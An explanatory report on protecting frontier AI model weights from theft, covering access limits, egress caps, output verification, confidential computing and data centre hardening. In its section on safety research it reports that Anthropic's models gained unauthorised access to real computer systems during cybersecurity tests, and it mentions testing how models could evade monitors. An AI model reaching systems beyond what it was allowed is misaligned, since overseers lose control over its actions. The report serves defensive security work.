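A lab can reduce the loss of productivity by starting security projects early. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a list of advice for chief information security officers, recommends explaining them to employees and getting their agreement. A lab that waits until security becomes critical may have to force its engineers to use whatever it can put together quickly, which would hurt productivity much more.

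### How many people should have access

The experts RAND consulted disagreed particularly about how many people a lab should authorise to access its weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the lab cut the number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

One reason to give few people access to the weights is that each additional person raises the chance of theft. Nobody knows the true risk per person, but suppose each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of stealing the weights or letting an attacker steal them, perhaps through a hacked computer. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 2 percent with 20 people, 10 percent with 100 and 63 percent with 1,000.

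The opposing case is that a large lab would have to keep most of its researchers away from its best models. RAND's reply is that more restrictive interfaces can significantly reduce this trade-off. Its SL3 benchmark, which also applies at SL4, sets separate limits for different kinds of access:

- 100 people may run arbitrary code on the weights with limited output
- 50 people may work with the weights directly on an isolated network
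- 20 people may make copies

There is no such limit on how many people can use the model indirectly, by sending it text and reading the answers. The figures are rough, and for the output-limited interface RAND also gives an example of 50 accounts, half the number in the list.

If an interface stopped 95 percent of attempted thefts, the yearly risk from 1,000 users would fall from 63 percent to about 5 percent, which is lower than the risk from 100 people with direct access. But this calculation again assumes that failures are independent. One serious flaw in the interface would expose the weights to anyone who controlled any of the 1,000 accounts, and OC4 attackers are good at finding such flaws. A lab therefore still has reason to limit the number of users, especially while the interface is new.

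The experts may disagree partly because they define access differently. Limiting access to the low tens of people looks feasible if access means the ability to read or copy weights, because most tasks do not require that ability. But if access includes running new kinds of experiments on large models, the limit would exclude many of the people whose job is to run them. Good interfaces largely solve the problem for evaluation and much of fine-tuning, but for interpretability and debugging, the lab still has to choose between slower work and giving more people broad access.

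### Whether safety research would suffer more

Some AI safety researchers argue that security strong enough to stop state attackers would slow both safety and capabilities research, and might slow safety research more. Nobody has a general theory that predicts how an advanced model will behave, so safety researchers learn a great deal by testing the most capable model available. They might check whether safety training has changed a model's behaviour, or look for ways it could evade a monitor.

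Strict security reduces the number of researchers who can work with model weights and the range of experiments they can run. Those with access wait longer for approvals, can export less data and have fewer colleagues to discuss results with. They may also be unable to use the newest models as research assistants, a loss that grows as the models improve.

Capabilities researchers face the same obstacles, but can try many of their ideas on small models first. Safety researchers often cannot, because a small model may not show the behaviour they want to study.

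The argument is weaker for safety work that does not need broad access. A researcher can test a monitor by placing it between the model and its tools, without reading any weights. Many other experiments only involve sending prompts and reading answers, which even the narrowest interface allows. The argument is strongest for interpretability and for experiments that retrain a model in unusual ways. It also applies to independent researchers, because the SL4 benchmark bars third parties from the weights and the protected set-up. They could study a leading model only with the tools the lab chose to offer.

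Security problems have already delayed some safety testing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it improved the test environments. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. These pauses were meant to contain the models rather than prevent theft, but they interrupted both safety and capabilities work.

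Evidence from classified research is mixed and mostly historical. During the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves limited most workers to the information they needed for their own tasks. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that this slowed the project. At the Los Alamos laboratory, Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings where scientists could discuss problems from across the laboratory. Los Alamos designed and tested an atomic bomb in a little over two years. This suggests that research at a closed site can be fast, but Los Alamos also allowed more open internal discussion than Groves preferred and had wartime priority for staff and materials.

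US nuclear weapons laboratories run very large simulations on classified networks, so demanding computation is possible without an internet connection. But we cannot infer from this how much faster the same scientists would work with one. AI researchers may also change their software more often than people who run established simulations, and so lose more time to approvals.

*Security Architecture Overview*, a summary of the SL5 design, describes a network for model development, training and internal use, with no connection to outside networks. The network could link several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco, which suggests that researchers would not all have to move to the data centre. The paper gives no evidence about how quickly they could work.

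Prototype data centres may provide some evidence of how much restricting access to weights slows research. MATS, a research training programme, reports that Thiergart's company is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. The wider project aims to plan how to achieve secure data centres and research workflows by 2028. Researchers could measure the slowdown directly by attempting the same tasks inside and outside a mock data centre.

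One can accept that security slows safety research without favoring weaker security. A thief could run a stolen model without any of the safeguards that the research produced, so a lab that expects its models to become very dangerous may reasonably accept slower research.

### Anthropic's hardening effort in spring 2026

The best-documented trade-off between security and other work at a frontier lab predates the July disclosures. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that traditional monitoring could not handle. It was also adding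 infrastructure too quickly for a security team of fixed capacity to keep up.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers rotated out of pretraining (the main stage of training) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The company lists six results:

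- It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.
- It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.
- It required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.
- It retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services.
- It tightened the isolated environments in which its workloads run.
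- It expanded monitoring of its machines, so that staff can see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

Some of these changes may keep slowing people down after the effort ends. Researchers without standing access have to request access when they need it. A script that downloads a dataset from the internet will fail on a cluster that blocks outgoing traffic, unless someone has approved the connection.

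If all 150 engineers spent three months on the effort, it took about 37 years of engineering time. The actual figure could be well above or below that, because Anthropic does not say how long each team took or how many researchers moved. It also does not say how much the effort delayed any model, which research it displaced, or whether experiments took longer afterwards. Some of the engineers' time also went into reliability and privacy, which the company might have needed to improve anyway.

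Anthropic used its month-long freeze on changes to its reinforcement learning tasks, which also began in April, to fix faulty tasks and to avoid accidentally training on models' written reasoning. The freeze was not meant to protect weights, so it is not part of the slowdown from restricting access to them.

The effort shows that a leading lab can interrupt both product development and research for security. But in August, after most teams had returned to their previous work, the company still counted itself among the developers below SL4, according to Faisal. Reaching SL4 would probably require considerably more work than the spring effort, as well as lasting restrictions on research.

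### Why ideas are harder to compartmentalise

A lab that wants to protect its research ideas, not just its weights, has to restrict conversations and documents as well as machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five categories of attackers that RAND uses for weights.

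How hard an idea is to protect depends on how complex it is, how many people need it, where it exists and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. A training recipe may exist in code, internal documents and its developers' memories, and a thief needs only one of these. The experts cited the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as a very valuable idea short enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Internal AI assistants create another risk, because an assistant with access to the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another.

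The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing ideas into groups and giving people access only to the groups they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who helps select training data and wants to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

| Level | How Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|
| No compartments | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read |
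| ISL1 | She reads the recipe in the other team's files, as any employee with a login could |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary |
| ISL3 | A researcher with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques; software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer; her copy carries a unique marker, and export restrictions follow any document she bases on it |
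| ISL5 | She does not know who works on the recipe; administrators pass on her request, and the answer arrives on physical media |

Permitted interfaces are much less useful here. An evaluator can use a model without reading its weights, but a researcher usually has to understand an idea to improve it. At ISL2 and above, Chen learns the answer to the question she asked and little else. If her data made a step in the recipe unnecessary, the two teams might never find out. She would also have to restart the process to ask a follow-up question.

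Even a short delay in spreading ideas could increase the computing power a lab needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a lab progressing at that rate fell one month behind, it would need about 9 percent more computing power to get the same result (2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09).

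The experts generally agreed that strong protection for ideas had serious drawbacks, and those who stressed the drawbacks did not usually dispute the need for security. The experts disagreed mainly about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in particular cases. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider ISL3 comparable to what security-conscious defence contractors and other regulated companies already do, but describe ISL4 and ISL5 as a fundamentally different way of operating.

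A lab that wants SL4 only for its weights can avoid most of these restrictions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that combines level 4 for weights with level 2 for ideas. In such a lab, compartmentalisation relies on managers and working habits to keep sensitive research within the teams that need it.

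## Why it is hard to limit how fast data leaves

The SL4 cap on outgoing data works because the weights are much larger than the short pieces of text most users need. It can make stealing the weights take months instead of hours, even if the attacker controls every computer that holds them. But a lab with a popular service has terabytes of legitimate data to send out, which makes a low cap difficult to impose.

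### How long a theft takes

The shortest time in which the weights can leave is:

time = size of the weights / rate of the outgoing connection

A hypothetical model of 2 terabytes contains 16 trillion bits, which gives these times:

| Outgoing connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| 25 kilobits per second, equal to RAND's suggested 5 percent of the weights per year | 20 years |

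The figures are illustrative, although Anthropic does describe its own weights as "multi-terabyte".

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains why slowing a theft helps. A very fast theft may finish before anyone can respond. If it takes days or weeks, staff have a chance to notice and stop it. If it takes years, the model may no longer be worth much by the time the thief has all of it.

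But a thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only 4 bits, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises labs to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. For the hypothetical model, that means 200 gigabytes, which could leave in 27 minutes at 1 gigabit per second or 19 days at 1 megabit per second. A limit of 5 percent of the full size per year would then delay the thief by two years instead of twenty.

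Extra copies of the weights also weaken the limit. If a lab keeps the weights at 20 sites and lets each site send out data equal to 5 percent of the weights' size per year, the sites together could send out one full copy a year. To get the intended protection, the lab would have to divide a single allowance among all its sites.

### What a busy service sends out

Suppose a service writes a million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each. It sends out 4 megabytes per second, or 2 terabytes, the size of the model's weights, in roughly six days. Any cap that lets this service operate would also let the full weights leave in that time. RAND's suggested allowance for this model, 100 gigabytes a year, would run out in about seven hours.

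Six days is the worst case, and it assumes the thief replaces every answer, which would soon lead customers to complain. A thief who used only 1 percent of the output would need about 580 days to take the full weights, or 58 days for a version a tenth of the size. The protection the cap gives therefore depends on what share of the output a thief could use without being noticed.

Spare capacity makes this harder to judge. If traffic averages 4 megabytes per second but reaches three times that at the busiest hour, the lab has to set the cap at 12 megabytes per second, which leaves 8 unused on average. That unused capacity could carry 2 terabytes in about three days without displacing any customer traffic. As a partial remedy, Rinberg and colleagues suggest letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request.

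Text is also the most compact output a model produces. A 1-megabyte image uses as much of the allowance as 250,000 tokens, so a lab that sells images or video needs a much higher cap than one that sells only text.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) made the best-known case that the totals might still be manageable. A lab that expected a model to write far more tokens than it had trained on would usually do better to spend more on training. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model trains on about 20 tokens per weight. A deployed model also reads many more tokens than it writes, and the text it reads does not have to leave the data centre. Greenblatt concluded that a lab's best model might write roughly as many tokens as it has weights.

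The service above would far exceed that estimate. It generates about 32 trillion tokens a year, while a 2-terabyte model has about a trillion weights if each takes 2 bytes. Greenblatt was very uncertain about the ratio and expected it to be worse for cheaper, heavily used models. Only the labs know their real figures.

A lab could also send less data for the same text. Greenblatt proposed a compression scheme in which a weaker model predicts what the main model will write, so that predictable words take up almost no space. If this reduced each token from 4 bytes to half a byte, the lab could cut the cap to one-eighth, and 2 terabytes would take 46 days to leave instead of six. The weaker model would have to run outside the protected zone to unpack the text, which would make that model easier to steal.

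Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the data centre itself, and about a 60 percent chance that compression and limits would be a useful defence without such a strong guarantee. Greenblatt later found the idea somewhat less compelling because some developers had moved towards smaller models. Reasoning models offset this trend because they write long chains of intermediate text that the customer does not need to receive.

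### Traffic inside the protected zone

The answers a lab sends to customers are a small part of the data it moves. During training, software regularly saves checkpoints, which record the state of the model so that training can resume after a fault. A checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out. It often includes the optimiser's working numbers, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. A 10-terabyte checkpoint would take two and a half years to send over a connection of 1 megabit per second.

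Reinforcement learning moves weights even more often. One group of machines runs the model on tasks while another adjusts the weights, and the first group must regularly receive the updated weights. Sending 2 terabytes every hour comes to 48 terabytes a day, or an average of 4.4 gigabits per second.

An egress cap does not have to slow any of this if the machines are all inside the same protected zone:

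| Data | Illustrative amount | Does it have to leave the zone? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to customers | 4 megabytes per second | Yes |
| Researchers' results | 1 gigabyte per researcher per month | Yes, but summaries take less |
| Checkpoints | 10 terabytes each | No, if the storage is inside |
| Updates in reinforcement learning | 2 terabytes each | No, if both groups of machines are inside |
| Weights for a new serving site | 2 terabytes per site | Yes |
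| Full logs of requests and answers | More than the answers themselves | Only if staff analyse them elsewhere |

An egress cap does not affect most training datasets, because they move inwards. The exception is a dataset that one model writes to train another model in a different zone.

Monitoring costs reflect how much more traffic a data centre carries internally than it exchanges with the outside. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that network taps, which copy traffic for inspection, would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price if installed on its outside connections. Optical taps on the internal network would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably have to record only random samples.

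Keeping heavy traffic inside requires a larger zone, with more machines, software and staff close to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues try to avoid this in their SL5 draft by keeping only the systems that need the weights in the innermost enclave. Experiments conducted by AI models run outside the enclave, on the wider isolated network.

New weights still have to reach every serving site. Twenty sites would need 40 terabytes per release, which staff could deliver on encrypted drives if releases are weeks apart. They could not deliver hourly updates between sites this way. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. Otherwise the lab needs fast, specially protected links between its data centres.

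### What a hardware limit adds

A hardware limit, unlike a software setting, holds even if an attacker takes over the computers behind it. In the SL5 draft's *Prevent Exfiltration* control, it is a final barrier that restricts how much a thief can take even when all detection fails.

The limit on outgoing data belongs at the boundary of the protected zone. RAND's example for SL3 is a server with two interfaces. One only accepts code and data, so researchers can upload as much as they like. The other only returns results, at no more than 400 kilobytes per hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At SL4 the limit has to cover the total across every continuous connection, because a forgotten maintenance line without a limit would make limits on the other connections pointless.

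The SL4 allowance is much stricter than those RAND suggests for individual researchers at SL3. Fifty researchers who each take out 1 gigabyte a month would take out 600 gigabytes a year, six times the SL4 allowance for a 2-terabyte model. To stay within that allowance, each researcher could take out only about 170 megabytes a month, and nobody else could take out anything.

A lab can reduce how much data it needs to send out. *Prevent Exfiltration* lists several ways: removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, and extracting only the necessary information. A capable model could also write a general plan for an experiment for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out.

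The main drawback of a hardware limit is that it is inflexible. A lab that underestimates demand cannot raise the limit with a configuration change when a new product becomes popular. To avoid this, a lab may be tempted to install a much faster connection than it needs, which removes most of the protection.

A rate limit also measures only how much data leaves, whereas MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that a network tap usually examines the content as well. The SL5 draft therefore combines the hardware cap with monitoring. It also requires alternative controls if the model is not much larger than the output it has to send, as would be true of the service above.

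### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

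To set up the controls, Anthropic also had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Any lab needs this inventory to set a sensible limit, so it gets some of the benefit before the limit is low enough to stop an attacker.

In February 2026, Anthropic said the controls were meant to make a large theft slower and easier to detect. This is a more modest goal than RAND's, which is to make the theft take years. Anthropic did not publish the rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take. It also did not describe the restrictions as hardware limits. In the spring, it introduced a default block on outgoing traffic, which reduces the number of connections that need a limit but does not slow the ones it permits.

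### Checking that answers are genuine

A public service needs a high cap on outgoing data, so a lab also needs to know whether the data sent within that cap is what the model wrote. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed a defence to check this and hope it will help labs move from SL3 to SL4. It addresses an attacker who controls the servers that run the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers.

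The defence relies on a model's answers being almost repeatable. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and software chooses a token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, prompt and seed, a second run should nearly always choose the same tokens. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which causes small rounding differences that occasionally change the choice.

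The system has three steps:

1. The server that handles customers' requests records each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate verification server takes a random sample of these records and processes them again with a trusted copy of the model. It scores how plausible each token is, allowing for rounding differences.
3. Security staff investigate large discrepancies. They can slow down the accounts involved or isolate a suspicious machine.

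An attacker who wants to avoid detection can use only tokens that an honest run might also have produced. Usually only one token qualifies at each position, so it can't carry hidden information. Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most an undetected attacker could send by adding up how much information could be hidden at the positions where more than one token qualifies.

They tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, an undetected attacker could send less than 0.5 percent of what unrestricted output would carry, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. For a 1-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte a day, the minimum time to steal it rises from about one day to more than 200. The same factor would raise the illustrative service's six days to about three years, or four months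 if the thief needed only a tenth of the data.

Verification takes only modest extra computing power because a model can process a finished text in one pass, instead of producing it token by token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that chips do this three to five times more efficiently for short texts. Checking all answers would therefore add roughly 20 to 33 percent to the computing power needed to generate them, and more when prompts are long, because the verification server has to process the prompts too.

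Checking a random sample of messages takes much less work than checking all of them. If 1 percent of messages contain stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. But if the lab checks the sample after the messages are sent, it can only detect a theft already in progress. To stop the data from leaving, the lab would have to check every message before sending it, which would make customers wait longer.

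False alarms could be a bigger burden than the computing. Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as 1 in 100 in their abstract but 1 in 10,000 in the main text. A service that checks a million tokens per second would get 10,000 false alarms per second at the first rate and 100 at the second. At either rate, staff would have to look for patterns across users or machines instead of investigating single tokens.

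The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker has not compromised the verification server.
- The records are complete, and nobody can alter them.
- The attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check.
- The attacker cannot influence the random numbers used to write the answers.
- The weights cannot leave by another route, such as a stolen drive, a developer's account or the timing of messages.

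An attacker with several zero-days might defeat some of these, especially if the verification server runs the same software as the servers it checks. The verification server also needs its own copy of the weights, but it only has to report whether an answer passed, so the lab can limit its output far more strictly than that of a server that sends answers to customers.

A busy commercial service may also give less repeatable answers than the test models did. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5 percent of the points they examined. The rate was 0.2 percent for a small Llama model on their own machines. More branching leaves more room for hidden data, so the 200-fold slowdown may not carry over to a frontier lab's service. The main tests left out speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a smaller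 model drafts the text.

### The dispute over rate limits

Some of RAND's experts thought limits on output were extremely useful for preventing theft and had little effect on legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Much of the disagreement about cost could come from the experts picturing different settings. What matters is how much data has to leave each year compared with the size of the weights. For the 2-terabyte model, some illustrative cases are:

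| Setting | Output per year | Share of the weights' size |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted service that writes 25 million answers of 1,000 tokens | 100 gigabytes | 5% |
| 50 researchers who each take out 1 gigabyte a month | 600 gigabytes | 30% |
| 5,000 employees who each receive a million tokens a day | 7.3 terabytes | 365% |
| Public service that writes a million tokens per second | 126 terabytes | 6,300% |

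The supporters have a strong case for the uses at the top of this table. A training cluster or a restricted government service can operate under a tight cap, particularly if the model is very large and its users need only text. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes such a design, with one-way connections and strictly separated systems. The design's limited connectivity and fixed software make it unsuitable for general use, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

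The critics are right about RAND's suggested 5 percent cap when it is applied to a large public service. It would shut the service down within hours, and compression would not reduce the outgoing data nearly enough to prevent this. The problem is worse for small models and for services that produce images or video. A looser cap combined with verification could still delay a theft considerably, but this protection depends on software and monitoring that an OC4 attacker may be able to defeat.

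A network cap does not stop a technician from carrying a drive out of the building, so an expert who expects attackers to use insiders will see less value in it. But forcing a foreign intelligence service to send or recruit someone is still a gain, because a person on site is much more likely to be arrested than a hacker abroad.

A tight cap on data leaving a lab's research cluster does not protect a model's weights if the public service holds the same weights under a looser cap, because a thief would target the public service. A strict limit is most practical for a model the lab has not released, such as Anthropic's internal Model 2. Even then, 5,000 employees with ordinary access would exceed the 5 percent allowance in about five days, so the lab would have to run most of their AI agents inside the protected zone and let out only the finished work.

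## Retrofitting chips, data centres and cloud contracts

SL4 also includes requirements for the chips that run the model and the buildings that house them, because a limit on outgoing data does not stop an attacker who can open a server and read its memory. Labs such as Anthropic cannot quickly change either, because they buy chips from other companies and run their models in other companies' data centres.

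### How confidential computing works

An accelerator currently needs unencrypted weights to run a large model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet practical for models of that size, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs. Confidential computing makes the weights readable only inside an enclave, a protected part of the hardware whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware also turns off debugging tools inside the enclave, since these could reveal what it is processing.

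A typical system works like this:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key-release service. It also gives the service a list of approved software, with a cryptographic fingerprint for each program.
2. When a server starts, its hardware takes fingerprints of the start-up code, the operating system and the program that runs the model.
3. The hardware signs these fingerprints with a secret key of its own. The signed record is called an attestation, and it proves which code is running.
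4. The key-release service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list. If everything matches, it sends the key to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the results before they leave.

Suppose a cloud administrator installs a modified program that saves a copy of the weights. The program's fingerprint no longer matches the approved one, so the service withholds the key and the administrator has only an encrypted file. But if the approved program contains a flaw that leaks the weights, the service still releases the key, because attestation identifies the code without showing that it is safe. The lab also has to approve a new fingerprint after every update, which adds work when updates are frequent.

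This typical system does not meet RAND's conditions for SL4, which require the key to originate inside the enclave and stay there. A key-release service holds the key outside the enclave, so an attacker who bribes or hacks the service's administrator could approve a malicious program and receive the key. The *Trust & Threat Model* in NVIDIA's documentation lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that the company's confidential computing does not cover.

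Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for models at SL4 or above, a lab may want to keep the weights inside enclaves from the start of training, so that its own staff never have direct access. This would protect strongly against insiders but make interpretability and debugging harder.

### What current accelerators protect

Enclaves were first available on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that manage a server. An AI model runs mostly on separate accelerators, so the protection has to cover them too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. The lab can use accelerators that have their own enclaves, or it can attach accelerators without enclaves to the CPU's enclave as an extension.

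An accelerator with its own enclave can receive the weights in two ways. In the simpler design, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the CPU passes along encrypted data that it cannot read. In the other design, an enclave on the CPU decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them on. With this design, an attacker who breaks into the CPU's enclave can take the weights without attacking the accelerator.

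Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a CPU enclave to control the isolation of the chips' memory and the checks on their code. Their SL5 draft requires the accelerator to protect itself even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. RAND's SL4 conditions do not explicitly require this, so reliance on the CPU is a weakness at SL4 but does not automatically rule a chip out.

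NVIDIA does not claim to protect against physical attacks, which is a bigger problem because SL4 explicitly requires resistance to them. Nor does it claim to protect against side channels, which are indirect clues such as power use or timing. It aims to protect against administrators of the host machine, network and storage, and against anyone who copies the weights from a disk.

| Condition for SL4 | What is available | What is missing |
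|---|---|---|
| The enclave resists physical attack | Protection from remote and privileged software access | Vendors exclude physical attacks |
| The key originates in the enclave and never leaves | Either an outside key-release service or keys generated in the enclave | The common design with an outside service does not meet the condition |
| Only audited, signed code runs, and only the model's response comes out | Attestation of the code | The lab has to do the audit itself, and on Blackwell the check depends on the CPU |

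Even auditing every program may not protect the weights. A server normally controls an accelerator by sending it a long series of small operations, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or moving a block to another part of memory. An attacker might arrange approved operations in an order that sends out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

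They consider two remedies promising. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's built-in software checks that operations arrive in an approved order. The accelerator also controls its own memory, so the CPU does not have to be trustworthy. Alternatively, a lab can combine many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or together. The lab would not have to wait for a chip vendor, but this would make its own software more complicated. It is still unclear whether either remedy works for everything a lab does, particularly training and interpretability.

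Large models also run on many accelerators at once, and the weights may be exposed on the cables between them. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*, which summarises a study by Lava Labs, reports that these fast internal networks are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. The SL5 draft requires hardware encryption on every link between accelerators that handle the most sensitive models.

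The protection also varies between manufacturers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reported that Google's accelerators, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic trains and runs models on TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and two kinds of Amazon chip, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to add to its NVIDIA chips. Each type of chip has its own security design. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a lab that protects its GPUs gains little if the same model runs on unprotected chips elsewhere. The lab could run its most sensitive model only on the best-protected chips, but would then have less computing power for it.

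RAND requires confidential computing only "when available", so a lab could follow the benchmark while using chips that lack it. To block the attack that confidential computing is meant to prevent, the lab would then have to rely mainly on controlling who can get near the machines.

### Performance costs and progress since 2024

Confidential computing slows a model mainly when data enters or leaves an enclave, because the hardware has to encrypt and decrypt it. The calculations inside the accelerator use ordinary unencrypted numbers. If *c* is the time a step spends calculating, *t* is the time it spends waiting for data, and encryption makes that wait *k* times longer, then:

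relative speed = (*c* + *t*) / (*c* + *k*·*t*)

Suppose a step takes 100 milliseconds and encryption doubles the time for transfers:

| Time spent waiting for data | Relative speed with encryption |
|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 99% |
| 10 milliseconds | 91% |
| 30 milliseconds | 77% |

These inputs are illustrative, but they show why a measurement for one kind of work may not apply to another. A chatbot on a single server receives and returns little text, and the server decrypts the weights only once, when it loads them. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators constantly exchange results, so the speed of encryption between them matters much more. In a one-gigawatt data centre, a 9 percent slowdown is equivalent to losing 90 megawatts of capacity.

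In mid-2024, RAND called confidential computing nascent and not ready for production, though feasible in the near term. By June 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered it in their clouds, with some of the guarantees a lab needs. NVIDIA's H100 supported it directly. NVIDIA now documents how a model's owner, a customer and a data centre operator can share a system without letting the operator read the weights.

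RAND's description is therefore out of date for protection against a cloud administrator who attacks through software, but it still fits the stronger protection that SL4 requires, which includes resistance to physical attack. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts what the field should work on. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Experts would be unlikely to rank these so highly if they considered existing products sufficient.

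### Which changes a running site can absorb

A data centre can tighten many of its physical controls without shutting down. RAND's SL4 measures include more guards and electronic surveillance, a detailed log of everyone who enters, and a ban on devices near the machines. SL3 already requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route from public areas to the servers, frequent sweeps for intruders, and regular searches for hidden devices. Most of these measures need staff and ordinary security equipment.

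Other measures depend on where the machines and cables are. The table gives a rough assessment of how hard each change would be.

| Measure | Adding it to a running site |
|---|---|
| Guards, entry logs and device bans | Easy, apart from the staff time |
| Removing Wi-Fi modules and sealing ports | Possible in batches, with each machine briefly out of service |
| One-way links for monitoring logs | Moderate; needs new equipment and cables |
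| Physically separate storage for weights | Hard if the weights are spread among other customers' or projects' machines |
| Specialised hardware on every outside connection | Depends on how many connections there are and whether suitable hardware exists |
| Full electromagnetic shielding | Very hard, because the barrier has to surround the room or rack |

SL4 requires protection only against the simplest ways of reading a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, so full shielding is mainly an SL5 requirement. Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 rules on ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where intelligence agencies handle secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier, with no gaps around pipes, ducts or cables.

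For machines that hold the most sensitive weights, they also require shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. AI racks use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat, so thick cables and cooling pipes or air ducts have to pass through the shield. The SL5 draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

Power and cooling systems are also a security risk. The computers that control the cooling may have a connection to the outside, for example so that a contractor can maintain them remotely. At SL4 this connection would need the same hardware controls as any other if it reached the network that holds the weights. RAND's SL3 advice already extends supply chain security to the air conditioners. Someone who can turn off the cooling can also shut down the site, but RAND's levels do not cover sabotage.

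### Monitoring and repairing a large cluster

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on guidance for AI data centres by publishing a draft, SP 800-239, for comment. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and concludes that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own. It leaves buildings, power and cooling to a separate project, so it gives little help with physical retrofits.

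The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in its February 2026 gap analysis, which found that widely used standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls remain useful. Ordinary data centres concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves, which they inspect at firewalls. In an AI training cluster, most traffic moves between accelerators, on networks that have no equivalent place to inspect or block it.

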